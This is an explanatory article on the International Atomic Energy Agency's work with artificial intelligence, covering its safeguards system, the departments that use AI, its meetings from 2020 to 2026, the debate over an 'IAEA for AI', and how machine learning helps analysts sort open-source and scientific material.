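# The IAEA and artificial intelligence: what the agency does with AI and whether it could oversee it

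## What the IAEA is and where AI enters its work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine, farming and research, and it checks that they do not use nuclear material for weapons. Since at least 2020 its staff have also worked on artificial intelligence (AI), partly as a tool for those checks and partly because the reactors, hospitals and laboratories that the agency serves are starting to use it. Since 2023 some AI executives and policy experts have also cited the agency as a model for an international body that would regulate AI.

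### Purposes and structure

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and it was established in 1957. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes mixed motives behind the proposal. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to legitimize nuclear development despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses.

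The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, includes both purposes, but not on equal terms. A booklet from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021) quotes the agency's fundamental objective, which is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Separately from that objective, the Statute authorises the agency to set up and run safeguards. The agency therefore promotes atomic energy and also polices one misuse of it.

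Three organs run the agency. The General Conference, which includes all member states, meets once a year and approves the budget. The Board of Governors, with 35 member states, meets several times a year, approves safeguards agreements and receives the inspectors' findings. The Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, does the daily work, including nearly everything the agency does with AI.

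### Safeguards in outline

The IAEA defines safeguards as technical measures for independently verifying that a state keeps its legal promise not to divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons or other nuclear explosives. A state consents to safeguards by concluding an agreement with the agency, and it then declares its nuclear material and admits inspectors. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A state may also conclude an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

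The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. Later counts are slightly higher, such as the 192 given in *Viewpoint*, a July 2026 article by Madden, one of the agency's safeguards evaluators.

Information about a state reaches the agency in three streams, which the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* sets out.

- **What the state declares.** This is the great majority of the information. It includes accounts of nuclear material, advance notice of transfers, and the design of facilities. States with an Additional Protocol also report on related activities.
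- **What the agency collects or works out itself.** Inspectors visit facilities, check them against the declared designs and take measurements, and staff in Vienna examine the material accounts.
- **Other information.** Analysts read government documents, operators' publications and scientific papers, and they buy commercial satellite images. Other states and organisations may volunteer information too. That third-party material makes up a very small part of the total, and the agency validates it and compares it with its other information.

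The field effort is large. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives figures for 2025 from a video the agency showed in Vienna: nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 seals. A seal is a tamper-evident fastening that shows whether anyone has opened a container or door since the last inspection.

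The streams become useful when analysts compare them. Suppose a state reports how much uranium a fuel plant received and how many fuel assemblies the plant made from it. Inspectors can check the report by counting and measuring what is there. Seals and camera footage help them establish whether anyone moved material between visits. A satellite image may show a building that is missing from the declared design, and a journal article may describe research that the state never mentioned. None of these discoveries proves a violation. The agency asks the state to explain anomalies and inconsistencies, and pursues the matter if the explanation does not satisfy it.

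The IAEA calls this continuing analysis state evaluation. According to the agency's training slides, evaluators compare all available information on a state, consider every plausible path by which it could acquire material for a weapon, and identify issues that need following up. They record the outcome in an annual State Evaluation Report, which forms the basis for the safeguards conclusion, the agency's formal yearly finding on the state. The Secretariat reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors.

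How much a conclusion covers depends on what the state has signed. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* gives the possible findings, here in shortened form:

| Agreement in force | Most the Secretariat can conclude |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
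| Item-specific agreement, for particular material or facilities | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement, for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| None | No conclusion |

The Secretariat can say "all" rather than "declared" in the top two rows only if it has completed its evaluations and found no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. This is much harder than checking the accounts of known plants, and many states that have signed both agreements still do not get the broader conclusion. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union noted that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, nearly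 half of the states in the top row.

These findings are also all negative in form, since the Secretariat reports that it has done enough work and has found no indication of diversion or misuse. The Secretariat itself judges whether something amounts to a safeguards concern. AI can help staff search more material for indications of diversion or misuse. Outside experts and agency staff discussed how far that help should go at a workshop in January 2025. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) records their position that AI can neither replace analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions.

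### The departments that deal with AI

Four of the Secretariat's six departments work on AI, and they do so for different reasons.

The Department of Safeguards applies AI to the agency's own information. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, an October 2022 article by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei in the agency's *Bulletin*, uses video to show why this is appealing. The agency then maintained more than 1,300 cameras that ran around the clock, and inspectors had to review the footage. Machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of hand-written rules, could take over part of that routine. The department also has a legal reason to try such tools, because safeguards agreements oblige the agency to take full account of technological developments. Another reason is defensive. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that AI may be used in producing nuclear material,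 including in enrichment and reprocessing, the stages that can yield material for a bomb.

The Department of Nuclear Sciences and Applications covers the widest range of subjects. *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science, and Technology* (Brown, 2022), which grew out of an agency meeting, describes AI for reading medical scans, predicting radiation doses, checking the authenticity of food and finding patterns in water data. Physicists use AI to compile nuclear data from publications and to model fusion experiments. Little of this work concerns weapons or inspection.

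The Department of Nuclear Energy deals with AI in power plants. Brown's list of uses includes automation, design optimisation and predicting maintenance needs. When Brown wrote, the industry was trying to move from pilot studies to wider application. The department also trains people. In March 2025 one of its staff co-directed a five-day workshop on machine learning in nuclear engineering at ICTP (2025), a theoretical physics centre in Italy. The agency has since also become interested in electricity for data centres, which AI companies need in growing amounts.

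For the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security, AI is both a tool and a hazard. It may help find radioactive material outside regulatory control, monitor workers' exposure, or spot insider threats at a plant. It may also give a security system weaknesses that neither the operator nor the system itself can readily detect, and Brown calls for significant investigation of cyberattacks on AI-enabled equipment.

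The volume also proposes services that the agency should provide to member states and researchers across all these fields: hosting and curating databases, managing data sharing, supporting training, and connecting nuclear specialists with AI and ethics specialists.

### AI on the agency's calendar, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 the IAEA's safeguards department held a three-day Emerging Technologies Workshop on five problems, one of which was how to use machine learning to help review surveillance video. IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020) shows that the department was already pursuing such software but had run into restrictions on sharing the footage and a lack of labelled recordings to train it on. Participants favoured small pilot projects.

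In September of that year, the agency held a public online event alongside its General Conference on AI in human health, water management and fusion research. The Dukakis Institute's *The Future of Atoms*, a reprint of the agency's notice, reports that over 300 people from 43 countries attended and calls the event the first IAEA meeting on AI for nuclear applications. In October 2021, the IAEA held what it called its first technical meeting on the subject, a five-day online gathering for participants nominated by their governments.

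That 2021 meeting covered 11 fields, from ethics and agriculture to safeguards verification. Slides by Barbarino, Dercon and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Technology and Applications*, record more than 300 designated participants from 59 member states. The slides also list 29 staff organisers, 17 from nuclear sciences, six from nuclear energy, five from safety and security, and one from safeguards. This suggests that the agency's early collective work on AI was centred outside the safeguards inspectorate, although a list of organisers is a poor measure of how much AI work a department does, particularly for a meeting with a scientific programme.

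The safeguards department held a workshop devoted to AI in Vienna from 27 to 29 January 2025. Thirty outside experts from universities, research institutes, governments and companies attended. Five countries (Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) paid for much of it through their Member State Support Programmes, the national schemes that supply the department with money, research, equipment or people. The discussion had widened over five years to include large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The department wanted material for its own AI strategy and policies as well as ideas for tools.

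The IAEA shifted its focus to energy at its *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy*, held on 3 and 4 December 2025. The symposium covered nuclear power for data centres and AI for the nuclear industry. More than 250 organisations took part, including technology companies, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IAEA hosts landmark symposium* (2025).

Both strands continued in 2026. SNETP's *IAEA-NEA Joint Workshop on Safety Considerations in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* announced that the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency planned a meeting on AI and robotics in nuclear fuel cycle facilities for 28 to 30 September. The programme included regulatory oversight, design and operational safety. In October Grossi presented his annual report to the UN General Assembly and, according to The New Indian Express' *Nuclear power could more than triple by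 2060, UN agency says*, named AI data centres among the causes of the growth he expects in nuclear power.

On 9 November, the safeguards department opened the symposium it holds every four years, with around 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, said its operating environment was testing its resilience and challenging it to innovate. According to Xinhua, he singled out progress in training, inspectors' equipment and cooperation with industry on reactor design.

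### User, adviser, overseer

These roles all count as "working on AI", but they differ in whose AI is involved and who can compel whom.

A *user of AI* applies it to its own work and has no authority over anyone else's. For example, a tax office might run a program to pick out suspicious returns. Its staff may learn a great deal about how the program fails on their data, and they can refuse to buy it, but they cannot demand to see what else the developer is building.

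An *adviser on AI inside the nuclear sector* helps governments, regulators and operators decide how AI should be used in nuclear installations and in related fields such as radiotherapy. It may write guidance, train people, convene meetings or maintain shared data. It considers AI models only as far as they affect the plant or clinic. Recipients decide what to do with the advice, and the national regulator still makes the binding decisions.

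An *AI overseer* is a body with the authority and skill to check AI developers or their models against agreed rules. It has authority if a developer, or the state where the developer operates, has accepted a duty to provide information and access, and refusal has consequences. Without that authority, the body could check only developers that invited it to. It has the skill if its own staff can test a model and interpret the results. Otherwise, it would have to rely on what developers told it.

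One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. The overseer could be a new organisation that copies parts of the IAEA's design, or the IAEA itself could be given authority over AI, and these two proposals are easy to confuse. Röhrlich recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA's creation as a precedent for regulating technology when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. A precedent points towards a new organisation, for which the design of safeguards matters more than the IAEA staff's knowledge of AI. The agency's experience with machine learning is far more directly relevant to the proposal to give it authority over AI.

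## Three views of the agency's place in AI oversight

People who discuss the IAEA and AI tend towards one of three views. On the *overseer view*, AI needs an international inspectorate, which could be the IAEA or a new body modelled on it. On the *nuclear-only view*, the agency should deal with AI where it affects nuclear material, nuclear plants or the spread of nuclear weapons, and leave the rest to others. On the *user-only view*, the agency uses AI in its own work, but neither that experience nor its nuclear record prepares it to supervise AI developers.

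### The proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology in 2019, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts. Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IAEA followed in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI suggested that AI regulation might need a model like the IAEA, according to Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the agency to promote the safe use of AI.

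Accounts differ on what Sam Altman wanted. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) report that he proposed an international agency akin to the IAEA. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) report that he suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, after the US regulator of nuclear plants. He may well have said both, but a national commission can give orders directly to the companies that run plants, while the IAEA deals with states, and its inspectors go where a state has agreed to let them in.

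Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, returned to the idea in 2025 when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who helped build the atomic bomb and later regretted it. According to AI Frontiers, Hassabis did not explicitly accept the comparison, but he called for an international institution to govern AI and cited the IAEA as an example.

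Altman, OpenAI, Guterres and Hassabis all had a new organisation in mind, and in these accounts none of them suggests giving AI oversight to the IAEA.

### The case for an overseer

Altman and others at OpenAI have argued that AI affects the whole world strongly enough to need an international regulator on the IAEA's scale. The journalist Maria Ressa made a similar point to UN News (2026): "Not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own." She said the United Nations could, but wondered whether its member states would act.

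Although the problem is global, inspectors would also need something to inspect, and supporters point to computer chips. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear approach overall but accept this part of the comparison. Training and running an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, much as building a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel. Few states could ever enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and few organisations can assemble enough computing power for a leading model. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

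Even fewer companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced ones, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. Supporters of controls on computing power argue that this narrow supply chain shows governments could regulate access to chips.

Under an agency broadly modelled on safeguards, a state would sign an agreement, declare its large data centres and the training runs planned there, and admit inspectors to check the declaration. The inspectors would report to a board of member states. Klyman and Piliero propose one part of this system, although they do not want all of it. They suggest that countries could notify each other before large training runs begin, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea.

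Neutral inspectors may also be acceptable where a rival's would not be. At an April 2026 event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* (2026), Grossi said that Iran would never admit American inspectors, but that all sides accepted that the IAEA would have to verify any agreement. The United States and China might be just as reluctant to let each other's engineers into their data centres, so an international inspectorate could be the only kind that both would tolerate. Grossi did not draw this parallel with AI, but it is probably the best argument for copying the agency's form.

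Supporters can also cite the agency's record. Afina and Lewis, who oppose copying the agency for AI oversight, call its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from the failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit the agency with discovering several breaches and, except in North Korea, helping to reverse them. Writing in June 2023, they included Iran among the successes "thus far". Three years later, inspectors were still waiting to return to the Iranian sites the United States bombed in the summer of 2025.

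A proposal for the IAEA itself to oversee AI would need other arguments. The agency already has a working inspectorate, a governing board and safeguards agreements with some 190 states, which a new organisation might take decades to build. Its staff have also worked with machine learning for several years. The agreements are less of an advantage than they appear, however, because they concern nuclear material and do not commit states to anything regarding their data centres.

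### A role confined to nuclear work

The nuclear-only view follows from a wider argument about who should govern AI. AI Frontiers points out that international institutions and national policies already cover almost every area where companies and governments might apply AI, from product safety and bank loans to weapons testing. It recommends upgrading those institutions rather than creating new frameworks. The article does not apply this argument to the IAEA, but by the same reasoning the agency can deal with AI in reactors if the civil aviation organisation deals with AI in aircraft.

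Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, takes a related position in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе* (2026). He says that most of the necessary law already exists in humanitarian law, human rights law and environmental obligations, and that the task is to connect it with AI. The same could hold for nuclear law, since an operator must still account for its uranium when a program keeps the accounts.

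Grossi's remarks in April also support this view. He said that international organisations tend to work very well when member states have agreed on a well-defined mandate and the organisation provides a clear service. His examples were the bodies for civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications. Nuclear installations are a well-defined field of this kind, unlike general-purpose AI.

Staying within the nuclear field has another advantage. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear work has fairly hard lines between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. Adding an AI system to a plant does not move that line. Inspectors still have to find out whether anyone has diverted material, although they may need to understand the software to know whether to trust its readings. They would not have to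 decide whether an AI model is dangerous in general.

What "touching" nuclear activities means depends on the case:

- Where AI handles or measures nuclear material, the agency has its firmest ground, because safeguards already give it access and a question to answer.
- In the operation of power plants, national regulators make the binding decisions and the agency advises. Afina and Lewis give a reason to take this seriously when they warn that critical infrastructure could become vulnerable through over-dependence on AI.
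- The spread of weapons knowledge is the hard case, since a general AI model might help someone to design a bomb although its developer has no connection with nuclear work.

Opinion on the weapons risk is unsettled. In June 2025, AI Frontiers called the risk uncertain but worth taking seriously. It compared AI with a larger supply of physics PhDs, which also makes weapons easier to acquire but which nobody regulates as a weapon. The comparison is limited because a model can be copied in minutes, while a doctorate takes years. Someone who holds the nuclear-only view might reasonably want IAEA specialists to help test general models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency would then be examining an AI company's product, which would bring this view closer to the overseer view.

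This view settles very little about the rest of AI, since it is compatible with a separate world agency for frontier AI and with having no such agency.

### Why critics reject the nuclear model

The best-known objections to an "IAEA for AI" concern the nuclear model. Afina and Lewis, Klyman and Piliero, and AI Frontiers all write about materials, weapons and treaties, and hardly discuss the agency's own use of AI. Their essays support the user-only view indirectly. If nuclear-style inspection does not suit AI, the agency's main skill is not useful for overseeing AI, which leaves only its experience of running AI tools on its own data.

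#### Agreement about the danger

Stewart argues that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Urgent dangers drove the development of nuclear safeguards, and in June 2023 he thought nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. That same month, Afina and Lewis found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They feared that talk of extinction was distracting from the harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups.

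Stewart's point is about political will, so new evidence or a serious accident could overturn it even if inspectors could do no more than they can now. The critics also disagree about the risk. Klyman and Piliero list catastrophic risk among the features AI and nuclear weapons share. They note that the nuclear rules were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope policymakers will regulate AI without a comparable disaster.

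The agency's origins only partly fit Stewart's account. Fear of nuclear war was a strong motive, but Eisenhower had others, and states joined partly for the benefits they would receive. A new AI agency could offer similar benefits, such as access to models or computing power, and might then need less agreement among states about the risk of catastrophe.

#### Something to measure

Afina and Lewis argue that safeguards depend on physical evidence. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave unique signatures, and inspectors can expose hidden nuclear work by detecting tiny traces of these materials. AI is mostly software and leaves nothing comparable, so they conclude that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

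Supporters of the overseer view can answer that inspectors would look for chips instead. AI Frontiers rejects this reply for several reasons. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Chinese companies may in time build their own supply chain. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also said he fears that relying on ever more computing power may stop producing rapid breakthroughs.

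Part of this criticism overlooks the IAEA's work. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot obtain elsewhere. That description fits the rules on selling nuclear technology better than it fits safeguards, which check whether a state keeps a promise. Safeguards apply to uranium even in countries that have plenty of it. An AI inspectorate could likewise check declared data centres even if every country made its own chips, provided the country had agreed. It would struggle with undeclared data centres, and smuggling and efficient algorithms make that problem worse. The lack of trace evidence is therefore the more serious objection to verification.

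Another AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes instead that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. It is answering sceptics who think that a slowdown agreement with China would need futuristic technology to prevent cheating. The auditors could read records and question staff, and would rely less on counting hardware, but both governments would have to permit this access.

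#### A line between permitted and forbidden

Safeguards inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Klyman and Piliero see no such clear division between peaceful and harmful uses of AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes business emails could produce disinformation.

AI Frontiers also argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons in strategic value. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI, like engines or electricity, becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. The one exception the article allows is a future superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, which might give its creator a lasting lead, but it describes this idea as ambiguous and unproven. The exception is important if the proposed agency is meant for frontier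 AI, where such a system would first appear.

An AI agreement could set its own threshold, for instance by requiring tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That threshold would be a convention, and negotiators would have to change it as algorithms improved. Klyman and Piliero's suggestions also need thresholds. They want companies to assess advanced models in secure facilities before release and governments to announce large training runs, so someone must decide which models are advanced and which runs are large.

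#### The speed of copying

States can usually notice the movement of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists. But as Klyman and Piliero explain, little can stop an AI model's spread once its developer has released it openly, and users can cheaply remove its protections with some further training. When they wrote in 2024, many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. Private companies also dominate the field, having built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two. An agreement between states would therefore have to reach a large and varied private industry.

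In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy also said that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is too difficult to control.

The argument is strong against any plan to restrict access to existing models, but weaker against inspection before release. Klyman and Piliero accept that restrictions on computing power can limit who builds the most advanced systems. The value of inspection depends on how long freely available models take to catch up. A two-year gap would give governments two years to prepare, but inspection would achieve little if the gap were three months, as AI Frontiers' argument about fast-following open models would imply at the extreme.

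### What the critics would do instead

These authors do not oppose the governance of AI, and several of their preferred models involve strict checks.

| Model | What it could contribute to AI governance | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration | Staged release of products, audits and risk assessments | Afina and Lewis; also named by AI Frontiers |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Shared evidence for international negotiations | Afina and Lewis |
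| International Telecommunication Union | Standards and rules that members revise regularly | Afina and Lewis; also named by AI Frontiers |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Coordinated, safe use of a widely available technology | AI Frontiers |
| Outer Space Treaty | State responsibility for what a country's companies do | Klyman and Piliero |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Tiers for laboratories of concern, without a global inspectorate | Klyman and Piliero |

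The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the American market, so an AI regulator modelled on it would have more power over companies than one modelled on the IAEA. It would also be national rather than international. The disagreement with Altman is smaller here than the essays' titles suggest, at least if he did propose a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI.

Klyman and Piliero would focus mainly on rules of behaviour. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and propose a joint statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations. They also recommend sharing safety technology with adversaries, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union designs for cryptographic locks on nuclear weapons. Neither measure requires an inspectorate, but without one each side would have to judge the other's compliance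 itself.

### What Grossi has said

Grossi discussed AI in a July 2026 interview with RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, which published the long version as *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026). On 7 July RIA Novosti also published a short item reporting that he opposed global control of AI. NAMPA's English wire story, *IAEA Chief Grossi Opposes Global Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used "oversight" instead of "control" in its headline. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, gave the same remarks a milder headline, *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), which means "Grossi doubts that global control of AI is possible".

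He is quoted as saying, "I am not a great believer in what some call the governance of AI." He found it almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all that in a bag and pretend to govern it. He was questioning whether governance is feasible, so the milder headline is the most accurate. The stronger ones are not far off, since someone who thinks a task is nearly impossible is unlikely to support an agency for it.

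He instead called for a practical approach based on some common criteria, according to RIA Novosti's paraphrase. In a direct quotation, he said it was very important to work with the companies at the forefront of the technology, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, to have certain minimum guarantees. He added that he was generally optimistic about AI.

The comparison with Rosatom suggests cooperation more than control. Elsewhere in the interview, Grossi said that the agency's only task at Bushehr, the Iranian nuclear plant that Rosatom helps to run, is inspection, and that it deals mainly with Iran. Its right to inspect comes from the state's treaty obligations, so working with a company would not by itself give anyone a right to enter an AI laboratory. It is unclear from the published sentence whether by "guarantees" Grossi meant loose assurances or something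 firmer, because the Russian word, *гарантии*, is also the standard term for IAEA safeguards. He did not say whether the IAEA or someone else should obtain them.

In a follow-up report on 8 July, RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that he would "of course" use AI in office but that the final decision must remain with a human. The report gives the office as "secretary general of the IAEA", a post that does not exist, so he may have meant either his present job or the one he was seeking. His answer matches the position of the agency's 2025 workshop that AI should not draw safeguards conclusions.

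Grossi was then a candidate for UN Secretary-General, as a photo caption in BTA's *Japan IAEA Grossi* (2026) had noted on 26 June. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and the three countries he said were impossible to oversee all have a veto there. A candidate has good reason not to promise them a new inspectorate. His doubts may still be sincere, and they are compatible with his remarks in April, when he mentioned AI as an area where people wanted another specialised organisation, called it "a bigger debate", and praised existing bodies for providing minimum common rules. Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that on 4 December the Security Council had eight candidates before it and had not yet agreed on a successor to Guterres.

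His words therefore give little support to the overseer view and fit the other two only loosely. He was also just one official speaking in an interview. The Board of Governors would have to decide on any change this large in the agency's work, and member states might have to agree to new law.

### Other venues at the UN

While the IAEA comparison circulated, the UN set up bodies of a different kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces them partly to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an advisory body that Guterres had appointed.

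The Panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. It published its first report on 1 July 2026, according to UN News. Its work informs the Global Dialogue, which brings governments together with researchers and civil society. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Gill told Kommersant that the Panel is now a permanent mechanism.

The Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue discusses it, but neither inspects anyone. This is close to what Afina and Lewis recommended in 2023, when they took the climate panel as their model and asked the UN to go a step beyond an advisory body. Guterres had favoured an agency like the IAEA, but the institutions set up in his term resemble the alternative that critics of that idea proposed. At the Dialogue he announced further initiatives, including a child safety pledge, a network to build countries' capacity, an AI fund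 and an environmental transparency scheme.

The Panel may still matter to the overseer view, because Stewart makes agreement on the threat a condition for collective action, and a standing scientific body could help produce that agreement. But the Panel's preliminary report does not obviously support inspections of frontier AI. Hickok and colleagues say it documented human rights violations, growing harm to women and children and the erosion of democratic institutions, and stressed an urgent need for guardrails. These harms are closer to the ones Afina and Lewis wanted attention paid to than to the catastrophe that prompted comparisons with nuclear weapons.

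Military AI has its own forums. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI in international security and on autonomous weapons, and a group of governmental experts is discussing a binding instrument on such weapons. An IAEA with a wider mandate would therefore work alongside several other bodies.

### Where the views divide

The three views lead to different predictions about what the agency can do, and most of these predictions can be checked against evidence. The questions about legal powers and transferable tools apply as much to a new body modelled on the IAEA as to the IAEA itself.

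1. **Technical practice.** Does analysing safeguards data with AI teach staff how advanced models behave, or only how to operate particular programs?
2. **Testing skill.** Could the methods by which the agency tests its own AI work on a developer's model, especially if the developer had reasons to hide a fault?
3. **Regulatory reach.** Does the agency's guidance on AI in nuclear plants bind anyone, and does it extend to the companies that supply the AI?
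4. **Energy.** AI companies want nuclear electricity for their data centres. Does this give the agency influence over them, or an interest in their growth that would compromise an overseer?
5. **Staff and money.** Could the agency recruit and pay enough AI specialists without weakening its nuclear inspections?
6. **Legal powers.** What may inspectors demand to see, and what follows when a state refuses, as Iran has done?
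7. **Transferable tools.** Which of the agency's methods, such as seals, cameras and material accounts, have a workable counterpart for chips, data centres or models?

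## How AI is used to analyse safeguards data

The IAEA's safeguards department applies AI to published text, satellite images, particle measurements, nuclear material accounts and surveillance pictures. A model usually narrows down what a specialist has to look at, and the specialist makes the finding. Analysts use some of the tools every day, while others were still under development when agency staff last described them. Performance figures are scarce, and the most impressive one comes from European Union inspectors rather than the IAEA.

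### Published material and OSIS

The Open Source Information System (OSIS) is the agency's internal database of published material relevant to safeguards. In its early years staff searched the web by hand, saved pages as PDF files and ran scripts to load them into the database. The agency has since automated much of this work with software of its own. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the current routine:

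1. **Collection.** The open-source team keeps a list of keywords on nuclear materials, technologies and the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to waste. Software searches the web for these words and retrieves news reports, government publications, company announcements, journal articles, blog posts and social media entries. It can also retrieve photos, video and audio. New entries arrive twice a day.
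2. **Tagging.** The software labels each entry with the country, any facility concerned, the publisher or author, and the stage of the fuel cycle.
3. **Ranking.** A model predicts how relevant the entry is to safeguards.
4. **Review.** An analyst confirms or discards the entry and corrects any wrong tags.

Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this task. The IAEA then uses the confirmed entries in its annual review of each state's nuclear programme.

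If a university announced a new laboratory for uranium chemistry, the software would collect the announcement and tag it with the country and the probable stage of the fuel cycle. The analyst could then check whether the state had declared the laboratory. If it had not, the agency would have a reason to ask the state about it.

An analyst with half an hour for several countries is likely to start with the highest-ranked items, so ranking an important item too low could delay its review. A gap in the keyword list is worse, because the software never collects the missed item and analysts have no chance to correct the mistake.

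The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process information. The agency wants to increase the number of software-collected entries that analysts confirm as relevant. This is a reasonable measure of useful output, although it does not account for relevant information the software missed. The agency reported gains in efficiency and effectiveness but did not quantify them.

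### Scientific papers and other text

Searching scientific papers by keyword can return irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. The word "centrifuge" appears in papers on both uranium enrichment and blood samples, and a researcher may describe a sensitive process without using any of the expected terms. Language-processing models can also use the surrounding words. A classifier, for example, learns from papers that specialists have sorted and then assigns new papers to the same categories. An analyst reads the papers in the relevant categories and compares them with what the state has declared.

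IAEA staff describe in general terms how they use AI to analyse safeguards data. In *Extracting the Signal from the Noise*, Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and colleagues (2023) combined recent language-processing methods with long-established ones to help analysts cope with a growing volume of information. Their summary does not include a measure of how well the methods performed.

National laboratories in the United States have built more specific tools. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* covers a demonstration of five techniques then in development at the Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest laboratories. They included:

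- NukeLM, a language model adapted to nuclear subjects, which sorts text into categories.
- S2AND, which helps to establish whether papers under the same name have the same author. An analyst could use it to follow a scientist who changes field without confusing that person with a namesake.
- A program that extracts tables from documents, so that analysts can search and compare the numbers.
- A tool for exploring how a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, arrived at its output.

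At the time of the demonstration, analysts still did most open-source processing by hand. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada Iturria, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI was already helping the agency with scientific publications and other large datasets. Both can be true, since software may sort the papers while people still read them.

For secrecy, the agency does some of its text analysis on a secure network with no internet connection, where analysts cannot use online translation services. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists abilities for which the safeguards department wants outside support, including processing many languages efficiently on that network. The department also wants better software for turning scanned documents of different formats into digital text. By mid-2025 it had introduced a tool that helps staff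 enter information from paper declarations.

The department has also introduced a chatbot based on a large language model. The IAEA says the chatbot helps with administrative work and runs offline on the agency's premises, which keeps the data private. The agency did not describe it as a tool for evaluating states.

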